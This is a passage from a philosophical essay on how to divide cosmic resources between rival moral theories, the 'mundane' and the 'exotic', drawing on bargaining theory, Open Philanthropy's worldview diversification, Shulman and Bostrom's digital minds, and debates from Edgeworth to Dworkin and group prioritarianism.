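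Trade can reduce the effect of credence on the final division. If we have only 1% credence in the mundane theory in Nardo's example, its agent starts with 1% of each resource. But the exotic agent values the mundane agent's 1% of the distal resources slightly more than all of its own proximal resources. Under the version proposed by Kaczmarek and colleagues, the mundane agent trades that 1% for enough proximal resources to hold about 51% of them.

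### Votes and favourites

In a *moral parliament*, delegates represent the theories in proportion to credence and vote on what to do. If they vote by simple majority and can't make deals, a theory with 51% of the delegates gets everything, including the Earth. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think voting rules suit theories that only rank options, because votes don't record how much better one option is than another. Trading votes would restore some of that information. A mundane delegate could support exotic plans for distant galaxies in return for votes to protect the Earth, and the parliament would then work much like the negotiations above.

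Under *My Favourite Theory*, we follow the theory we have the most credence in. Nardo notes that this never produces a stratified utopia, since 51% credence in exotic values would give them the whole cosmos. The result also depends on how we count theories. Suppose we have 40% credence in the mundane theory and 6% in each of ten exotic rivals. The mundane theory then gets everything, though we are 60% confident that some exotic theory is right. If we instead count the ten rivals as versions of a single theory, that theory gets everything.

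The table below shows how many of the 100 units go to exotic use in the two-theory example under each approach.

| Approach | Equal credence | 1% credence in the exotic theory |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, with a fallback of nothing | 97 | 73 |
| Endowments in proportion to credence | 50 | 1 |
| My Favourite Theory | Tie | 0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, c = 0.01 | 97 | 69 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, c = 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

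Only the last two rows depend on c. The first three differ so much from one another that deciding not to compare theories does very little to determine who should get the galaxies.

### A foundation that divided its money

Open Philanthropy, which advises the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, on giving away their fortune, has faced a practical version of this problem. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes how one moral view could take over its budget. Some people think chickens hardly matter compared with humans, while others think they matter at least 1–10% as much. If the others are right, improving the lives of farm animals could be a better use of money than almost anything else, because farms treat billions of chickens very cruelly.

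Open Philanthropy's argument for spreading its money across worldviews depended largely on uncertainty about which were most reasonable. Investors diversify partly to avoid ruin, but Karnofsky wrote in *Worldview diversification* that Open Philanthropy aimed to be risk neutral, since a funder that does no good in some year doesn't go bankrupt.

*Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, describes the plan that followed. The foundation would divide its money into "buckets", one for each worldview, and imagine each bucket as a person with different values. It compared this plan to an agreement between friends who buy lottery tickets together and split any winnings. People with different values might have made a similar agreement before they knew which of them would become rich.

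Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, proposed dividing the money according to credence, the "total value at stake" on each worldview, and "fairness agreements" between worldviews. Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least 50% of its capital for allocations focused on the long-term future. The stakes may be astronomically larger on worldviews with this focus than on any other, so strictly maximising expected value could have given them all the money. The plan gave them the largest share but, for reasons of fairness, left some for other worldviews.

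This is the closest real example of giving a higher-stakes view a larger share, but the fact that careful people found it tolerable doesn't show that it is correct. Kaczmarek and colleagues call the rationale "somewhat imprecise" and note that the worldviews combine moral and factual beliefs. Some of the extra value at stake may therefore come from factual beliefs, where comparison is uncontroversial. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, in April 2024. The organisation still hosts Karnofsky's 2016 essay, with a note that some of its content may be out of date.

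### Bargains between real parties

If the parties are people or digital minds, they may actually fight if bargaining fails. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% of the resources and humans 0.01%. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that humans would do better under this compromise than in a winner-takes-all struggle unless their chance of winning is above about 90%, and that super-beneficiaries would do better unless their chance is above 99.99%.

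The 90% figure is an estimate of the share of their potential value that humans would get from their 0.01% of the resources, so it depends on how easily humans are satisfied. In the two-theory example, mundane values get only 9% of their potential value from 0.01% of the resources, which is much worse than an even chance of getting everything. They would have to saturate about 90 times as fast to get 90%. This is quite possible, since 0.01% of 20 billion galaxies is still two million.

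Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons to favour the compromise in advance. It hedges against moral error, respects the variety of moral views, and may be the most that either side can realistically get. They think dividing the resources is easier than keeping the division in place once digital minds outnumber and outpace humans, because humans will then depend on an agreement that the stronger side no longer needs. One suggestion is to create a large majority of digital minds who are happy and want to preserve the arrangement. They admit that designing minds to consent may be wrong, just as it might be wrong to engineer children to obey their parents.

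Lloyd's theory raises a similar problem for agreements between moral theories. Lloyd holds that a person should act as if they had always had their present credences, so that the "dead hand" of earlier opinions doesn't govern them. On this view, a society whose credence in mundane values fell from 50% to 1% would have to reopen the deal. In Nardo's example, under the version proposed by Kaczmarek and colleagues, mundane values' share of the proximal resources would fall from all to about half.

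### What makes trade worthwhile

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* lists differences between groups that would leave room for trade even in a very advanced society. Some groups will want rocky planets and others beautiful regions of space. Some will care especially about the solar system, want their resources sooner, or be more willing to gamble on whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Forethought also expects superintelligent AI to make contracts much easier to enforce and good trades easier to find.

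Two groups may not need separate resources. Hedonists who care only about bliss and a group that cares mainly about wisdom could create a society of people who are both blissful and wise. Forethought calls such views "resource-compatible".

Two linear theories will probably gain much less from trade. Supporters of each want every galaxy, and the most efficient use of a galaxy according to one theory is unlikely to be worth much according to the other. Similar views can be harder to reconcile than very different ones. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, they have little to offer each other, but either could easily trade with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Trade between mundane and exotic values therefore solves only part of the problem, because the exotic share still has to be divided among hedonists, temple builders and others who each want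 all of it, and trading with each other helps them little.

The parties also might not make the trades available to them. If a few people hold all the power, many values will have no one to bargain for them. Under majority rule, the majority could ban something it only mildly dislikes, even if a minority values it above everything else.

### Harmful ideals and threats

The examples so far assume that neither side minds how the other uses its share. In the earlier variant, the mundane theory finds exotic use abhorrent and subtracts 0.01 for each unit of it. If both sides get nothing when bargaining fails, the Nash solution for this variant gives mundane use 50.2 units, up from 3.06. The mundane agent wants the extra units mainly to keep them from the exotic agent.

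A deal about *how* the exotic side uses its share might do better. Suppose each side starts with 50 units, and an inoffensive alternative is 90% as good on the exotic theory. The mundane agent can offer some of its units in return for a promise to use the alternative. Under the Nash bargaining solution, it would hand over about 47 units and keep 2.9. Exotic value would rise from 50c to about 87c, and the mundane side would get rid of something it hates by giving up galaxies it hardly wants. Nardo suggests that the people most troubled by suffering in nature usually care even more about distant resources, which leaves room for deals like this. But Nardo has no good answer for someone who cares only that Earth is free of suffering.

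The same deal gives the exotic side a reason to exaggerate. If the mundane side will give up 47 units to prevent an abhorrent practice, someone might threaten the practice without wanting it. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Bob will probably see the world as worse because of Alice, whether or not he gives in.

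In Nash's formula, a threat lowers the victim's fallback. If the exotic side could credibly commit to leaving the mundane side with a value of −1 instead of 0 when talks fail, without worsening its own fallback, mundane use would get 2.1 units instead of 3.06. Threats could do far more damage if carried out. Forethought warns that using even a small fraction of resources to carry them out could destroy most of the future's value on theories that count bads more heavily than goods, or that cap the value of goods but not the disvalue of bads. It adds that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if no one carries out a threat.

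## Does being able to do more with resources create a claim to them?

The claim that exotic values deserve more resources because they can do more with them resembles an older claim about people. In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), the economist Francis Edgeworth asked how to divide wealth and work to produce the most happiness. He concluded that people who get more pleasure from wealth should have more of it. Most of the replies to him apply only partly to value systems.

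### Edgeworth's proof

Edgeworth defined a person as having a greater capacity for happiness than another if he gets more pleasure from any given amount of wealth and also more extra pleasure from each addition to it. Edgeworth knew that someone could have more of the first, total capacity, but less of the second, marginal capacity. People who care most about affection and virtue might get more pleasure from a bare minimum of wealth than sensualists could get from any fortune, while the sensualists gained more from each addition. In that case, he thought, total capacity would matter mainly for questions about population, and marginal capacity for dividing the wealth.

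In the two-theory example, Edgeworth's definition also leaves mundane and exotic use unranked when c is between about 0.00001 and 10. Exotic use has the greater capacity in both respects only above that range, and mundane use only below it.

In his proof, he first gives everyone just enough wealth to make life neither pleasant nor unpleasant, then hands out the rest in small amounts. The first amount goes to one of the people with the greatest capacity for pleasure. The second goes to another of them, because he assumes that each addition to a person's wealth brings less pleasure than the one before. Eventually these people have so much that the next amount would bring more pleasure to someone in the group with the next-greatest capacity, so that group starts to receive wealth too. People of equal capacity end up with equal wealth, and "the more capable of pleasure shall have more means".

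Suppose that Ada gets 2√x units of pleasure from x units of wealth, that Ben gets √x, and that they have 100 units to share. Total pleasure is highest when Ada gets 80 units and Ben gets 20, because an extra unit would then add the same amount of pleasure for either of them. Compared with an equal split, this raises total pleasure by about 5%, from 21.2 to 22.4, but cuts Ben's wealth by 60%.

The result changes if nobody is guaranteed the minimum and resources are very scarce. Edgeworth supposes that having nothing is infinitely painful. Shares then become more equal as the total shrinks, until in a famine even people of unequal capacity get the same amount, leaving aside any effects on later generations. This exception gives no reason to divide 20 billion galaxies equally, but the assumption behind it would protect mundane values from losing everything. If losing the last of what people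 love were infinitely bad by mundane standards, no finite c could justify taking it.

### Supposed differences

Edgeworth thought his reasoning explained why many good and wise people had approved of privilege. He listed the privileges of humans over animals, of "civilised above savage", of birth, of talent and of men over women. People felt these were right, he thought, because of "supposed differences of capacity". In his account, people of rank had received the means to enjoy life's refinements, while the lower classes had received the work they seemed best able to do. Similarly, he argued that people who tire less easily should do enough extra work to end up more tired than the rest. He also concluded that people above a certain capacity should have as many children as possible and people below it none, though he warned that such abstract rules would need changing in practice.

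In *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one*, Guidi traces how Edgeworth changed the utilitarian motto in the title. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill took it to mean that equal amounts of happiness matter equally, whoever has them. Edgeworth agreed, but if people's capacities for happiness differ, equal concern for happiness leads to unequal wealth. In 1881 he proposed that "every just perceivable increment of pleasure", rather than every person, should count for one.

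Edgeworth's proof works if its assumptions hold, but applying it requires measurements he didn't have. He couldn't check, for example, whether an aristocrat enjoyed dinner more than a labourer did. He admitted that some of his applications rested on supposed differences, and nearly all of these favoured men of his own class. Estimates of how much value exotic uses could produce deserve similar suspicion when they come from people who already favour those uses, although engineers could at least check how much energy a digital mind needs.

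Later economists who favoured redistribution had to assume that no such differences existed. Arthur Pigou conceded in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that his argument for moving income from rich to poor would change if the rich and the poor were "two races with different mental constitutions".

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) denied that anyone could show whether one person gets more satisfaction from an income than another. We can find out which of two goods a person prefers by asking them or watching what they choose, but neither method lets us compare two people's satisfaction. Testing their blood wouldn't help either, because "that would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". Robbins imagined someone from another civilisation who insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from an income as members of a lower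 one. We might laugh at him or get angry, but we couldn't prove him wrong.

This person reappears as a Brahmin in Robbins's 1938 reply to the economist Roy Harrod. When an official explains Bentham's principles to him, the Brahmin objects that he is ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable nearby. Robbins had no sympathy with him, but thought that the usual methods of proof couldn't settle their disagreement. Scarantino recounts in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* that Robbins had started out as a utilitarian and found this conclusion hard to accept.

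The economist Stanley Jevons gave an earlier and more exact version in 1871, which Levy and Peart quote in *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (2016). He wrote that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another, but if it were more sensitive "in a like ratio in all directions", we would never discover the difference. This is the arbitrary unit argument applied to people, since multiplying all of someone's pleasures by a thousand leaves their choices unchanged.

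Robbins's critics thought he demanded too much certainty from comparisons of utility between people. According to Scarantino, Lindley Fraser accepted that these comparisons were uncertain but saw no reason to exclude them from a social science, and Harrod was content with cautious judgements based on common sense. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* also defends the comparisons on grounds of common sense. The critics seem right about people. We have similar bodies and nervous systems, so it is reasonable to presume that a toothache hurts a Brahmin and an untouchable about equally. Rival moral theories have no bodies or nervous systems to compare, so anyone who presumes that they have equal capacities needs some other reason.

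Robbins also pointed out that showing a policy produces more satisfaction doesn't by itself show that we ought to adopt it, which would be true even if we could measure satisfaction perfectly. For the same reason, premise 4 of the argument for exotic values, that resources should go where they yield the most value, needs its own defence. The premise is easier to defend than Robbins's example, because "value" already means what is worth having by some standard, but it still doesn't establish whom we would wrong by choosing less value.

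### Equal shares under ignorance

If we can't tell whose capacity is greater, perhaps everyone should get an equal share. Guidi finds an early form of this idea in a manuscript Bentham wrote around the start of the French Revolution. Bentham argued that since we can't determine how much happiness different people are capable of, we should start by assuming that everyone's capacity is the same, which will be at least as near the truth as any other general assumption.

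In *The Economics of Control* (1944), the economist Abba Lerner argued for dividing income equally even if some people get more satisfaction from it than others. He assumed only that we don't know who those people are, and that each person's extra income brings less and less satisfaction. Suppose one of Ada and Ben gets 2√x units of satisfaction from x units of wealth and the other gets √x, and each is equally likely to be the one who gets more. If we give 80 units to Ada and 20 to Ben, total satisfaction is 22.4 if we have guessed right and 17.9 if we have guessed wrong, which averages 20.1. An equal split yields 21.2 either way. Any unequal split does worse on average, because a wrong guess loses more satisfaction than a right guess gains.

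Lerner's case for equality depends on our not knowing who gets more satisfaction from income. In a 1947 review, Milton Friedman asked what Lerner would say if a hundred Americans turned out to be vastly more efficient pleasure machines than everyone else. Lerner's argument would then imply that they should be made vastly richer, and Friedman doubted that Lerner would accept this.

Lerner's argument has a more immediate problem when applied to rival theories, because it relies on diminishing returns and these theories may not have them. Suppose that hedonists and temple builders both have linear theories, that one theory gets 2 points of value from each unit and the other gets 1, and that we have no idea which is which. Each unit is then worth 1.5 points on average, whoever gets it, so every division of the 100 units has an expected value of 150. An equal split guarantees 150, while giving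 everything to one side yields either 200 or 100. Someone who dislikes risk has a reason to prefer the equal split, but Lerner's argument doesn't depend on disliking risk.

The argument also doesn't support an equal split between mundane and exotic values. Lerner treats his two people as interchangeable because anything that might be true of one might equally be true of the other, but we already know that the mundane theory saturates and the exotic one doesn't. If c is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.1 when we measure in mundane units, maximising expected value gives mundane use 1.3 units rather than the 50 it would get from an equal split, though the two-envelopes problem makes even that figure doubtful.

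Lerner's argument fits mundane values best when we compare them with one another. Two peoples might each want enough land to keep their own way of life going. Each extra valley matters less to them than the last, and nobody knows in advance who would get more out of it, so an equal division is sensible. But the argument still requires their satisfactions to be comparable in principle. If there is no fact about which people would get more value from the land, we can't assign equal probabilities to the two possibilities, and Lerner's average has no meaning.

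### Getting less out of more

Ben's position in Edgeworth's scheme looks unfair even if we know exactly how much pleasure he gets. At equal wealth, Ada is already twice as happy as he is. After Edgeworth moves 30 units from Ben to Ada, she is four times as happy. Ben is worse off first because of his lower capacity, and then because that capacity gets him a smaller share. This is hard to accept if we imagine that Ben has a painful disability.

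In the early 1970s, Amartya Sen made this objection into a principle, the weak equity axiom. If one person would be worse off than another whenever they had the same income, a fair division must give the first person more income. Gilardone, in *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen*, describes the axiom as evidence of how much Sen had learned from John Rawls, whose theory of justice gives priority to the worst off. Even an extra penny would satisfy the axiom, so it rules out Edgeworth's division without requiring equal happiness.

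The table below shows what different principles would give Ada and Ben.

| Principle | Ada's wealth | Ben's wealth | Ada's pleasure | Ben's pleasure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total pleasure | 80 | 20 | 17.9 | 4.5 | 22.4 |
| Equal wealth | 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |
| Equal pleasure | 20 | 80 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 17.9 |

Ada's capacity gains her 80 units under the first principle and loses her 30 under the third. Her capacity is the same under every principle, so it can't determine whether she should get more. We first need a principle of fairness to determine whether her capacity counts for her, against her or not at all.

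Each of the two extreme principles has a famous counterexample. The one against maximising total happiness is the utility monster from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a creature that gains enormously more from any sacrifice than its victims lose. The principle would require us to sacrifice everyone to it. Under Edgeworth's rule, Ben keeps 20 units because Ada's pleasure rises more and more slowly as she gets richer. The monster's pleasure need not slow down as it receives more. A linear theory's gains don't slow down either, so if its c is above 10, all the resources go to it and none are left for mundane use.

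The monster example leads most readers to reject unrestricted maximising, but it doesn't show that capacity never matters. A doctor with a single dose of a drug should usually give it to a patient it will cure rather than an equally sick patient it will barely help. The first patient could fairly complain if the dose went elsewhere. Capacity matters in this case because it determines how much the patient loses by going without. But capacity wouldn't justify taking the second patient's own medicine to make a healthy person feel even better. So a being that can benefit greatly may have a claim, but its strength depends on how badly off the being is without the resources and on who must give them up.

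Ronald Dworkin's *What Is Equality?* (1981) gives a counterexample to equal welfare. Louis deliberately cultivates an expensive taste, such as one for plovers' eggs, and now needs more money than other people to be equally satisfied. A society committed to equal welfare would have to pay for the eggs. Dworkin thinks Louis should instead get an equal share of resources and decide for himself whether the eggs are worth what they cost.

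Exotic values resemble the monster if we measure value in absolute terms, because they are extremely efficient when c is large. They resemble Louis if we measure the fraction of its potential that each theory achieves, because the exotic theory needs 97 of the 100 units to reach the 97% that the mundane theory reaches with three. The two arguments for giving exotic values most of the cosmos therefore rely on opposite features. The argument from range relies on how productive exotic values are, while Nardo's argument that the 99/1 split is fair relies on how hard they are to satisfy. Dworkin's objection applies to Nardo's argument. An advocate of mundane values could ask why they should lose 47 of their 50 units because someone else has adopted a theory with no ceiling.

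Dworkin's own test of fairness is more favourable to the split. He imagines shipwrecked people using equal numbers of clamshells to bid for everything on an island, and counts the result as fair if nobody would rather have someone else's bundle. With a single resource, equal bids buy 50 units each. But in Nardo's example with near and distant resources, each side ends up with the region it prefers and wouldn't swap, whatever c is.

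T. M. Scanlon, in *Preference and Urgency* (1975), gives another reason to separate how much people want something from what others owe them. Someone might be willing to go without decent food to build a monument to his god, but that doesn't mean he has as strong a claim to help with the monument as he would have to help with getting food. The same seems true of someone who wants to fill a galaxy with temples, however much value that person's theory assigns to the billionth temple.

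### Who could complain?

All of these arguments concern people, who can be hungry, hurt or insulted. A theory such as hedonism has no welfare, so it is no better or worse off whether we fill a galaxy with bliss or leave it empty. When Nardo suggests that exotic values might "deserve" more, the word can therefore apply only to the people who hold those values or to the beings who would live in the galaxies.

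If a single person is torn between the two theories and gives every galaxy to exotic use, this also isn't unfair to the mundane theory. The unskilled cousin in the orchard example could appeal to the will, but a theory in someone's head has no comparable claim to resources. The person may still have made a terrible mistake about what matters. For them, the argument from greater capacity has to be judged as a claim about value.

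A society divided between the two views is different because it contains people who can complain. Someone with mundane values whose home is about to be turned into a computer has a very strong complaint, since they would lose almost everything they care about for the sake of a theory they reject. A high c doesn't answer this complaint, just as the Brahmin's capacity for happiness wouldn't answer the complaint of an untouchable whose field he wanted. Someone who objects to losing the fortieth of their 50 units has a much weaker complaint, because by their own standard that unit adds almost nothing. Weighing what people stand to lose gives a division close to Nardo's without assuming that both theories have the same maximum value.

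People with exotic values can complain too. A temple builder who gets nothing has lost a life's ambition. A total utilitarian's complaint is odder, because under total utilitarianism the reason to fill a galaxy with happy minds is that the minds would be happy, and the satisfaction of the few people who wanted it filled hardly counts. A utilitarian who demands a larger share out of fairness to utilitarians is therefore relying on a kind of claim that isn't basic in their own theory.

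Shares owed to people would also depend on how many people hold each view and on what they already have. One thoughtful person with 99% credence in hedonism doesn't gain a claim to 99% of other people's galaxies. Discovering a more efficient way to produce bliss changes neither the number of people nor their holdings.

### Beings who don't exist yet

If super-beneficiaries already existed and needed resources to go on living, they could complain of being deprived just as humans could. But none exist today. We may have reasons to create such happy minds, as total utilitarians believe, but not creating a mind doesn't wrong it, because it never exists to be deprived of anything.

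In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (2013), Nicholas Agar uses this asymmetry to argue against creating "post-persons", whose moral status would be so much higher than ours that it might be right to sacrifice us for them in an emergency. He compares creating them to creating especially needy beings. We have no obligation to create such beings, and if we don't, their needs never arise. The argument also applies to super-beneficiaries, which differ from humans in how much they gain from resources and needn't have a higher moral status. Creating them would give claims against us to beings that until then were only physically possible.

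The argument is strongest where humans and the new beings would compete for the same resources. It gives little reason to leave a galaxy empty if humans will never want it and any inhabitants could never threaten the Earth. Total utilitarians will add that avoiding needs by not creating these beings also means forgoing enormous happiness. That is a loss by their standard, but it isn't an injustice to anyone.

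If the new beings do come to exist, a view called *group prioritarianism* offers a way to divide resources with them. It responds to an argument for replacing humanity. Suppose the resources that sustain one happy human could sustain ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much well-being. Replacing the human with the ten would increase both total and average well-being. Ordinary prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to worse-off individuals, would also favor the replacement, because all ten would be very well off. Repeating the step would eventually leave no humans.

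Group prioritarianism blocks this by giving extra weight to worse-off *groups*. It adds up the well-being within each group, applies a function g that rises more and more slowly, and then adds the results:

value = g(human well-being) + g(super-beneficiary well-being)

On this view, once super-beneficiaries have a vast amount of well-being, giving them a little more adds less value than keeping some humans. A mixed world is therefore better than a uniform one, even if diversity is not a good in itself. How much humans get depends on g, as the table shows for super-beneficiaries 1,000 or 10,000 times as efficient as humans.

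| g(w), where w is a group's well-being | Human share at 1,000 times | Human share at 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| √w | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| log w | 50% | 50% |
| −1/w | 96.9% | 99.0% |

With the square root, the more efficient group gets more, so Edgeworth's conclusion returns at the level of groups. The 0.01% in the first row is the share that Shulman and Bostrom suggested for humans. With the logarithm, efficiency makes no difference. Maximising the sum of two logarithms is the same as maximising the product of the two groups' well-being, as the Nash solution does when both sides start from nothing. With a function that flattens out even faster, greater efficiency reduces a group's share. Some humans stay alive under all three versions, but we can't choose between them by appealing to fairness to groups.

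The view also needs a way to decide what counts as a group. It becomes ordinary prioritarianism if every individual is a group, and the kind of view it was meant to replace if everyone belongs to one group. One suggestion is to use a distinction to separate groups if it helps explain large differences in well-being, as the distinction between humans and super-beneficiaries would. Even with sensible groups, the view can have harsh results. If there are a handful of very happy royals and an astronomically large population whose lives are barely worth living, the larger group may have so much total well-being that adding one mediocre life to the royal group counts for more than doubling the well-being of everyone else.

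A defender can add that worlds with different groups are incomparable, so that adding a new group never makes the world better. This avoids giving us a reason to create super-beneficiaries, but it also implies that adding a group never makes the world worse. Oppressing bald people until they form a separate group would then no longer count as making things worse, which is a serious drawback of protecting humanity this way.

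Group prioritarianism also counts only well-being, so it can divide resources between humans and happy machines but not between humans and a theory.
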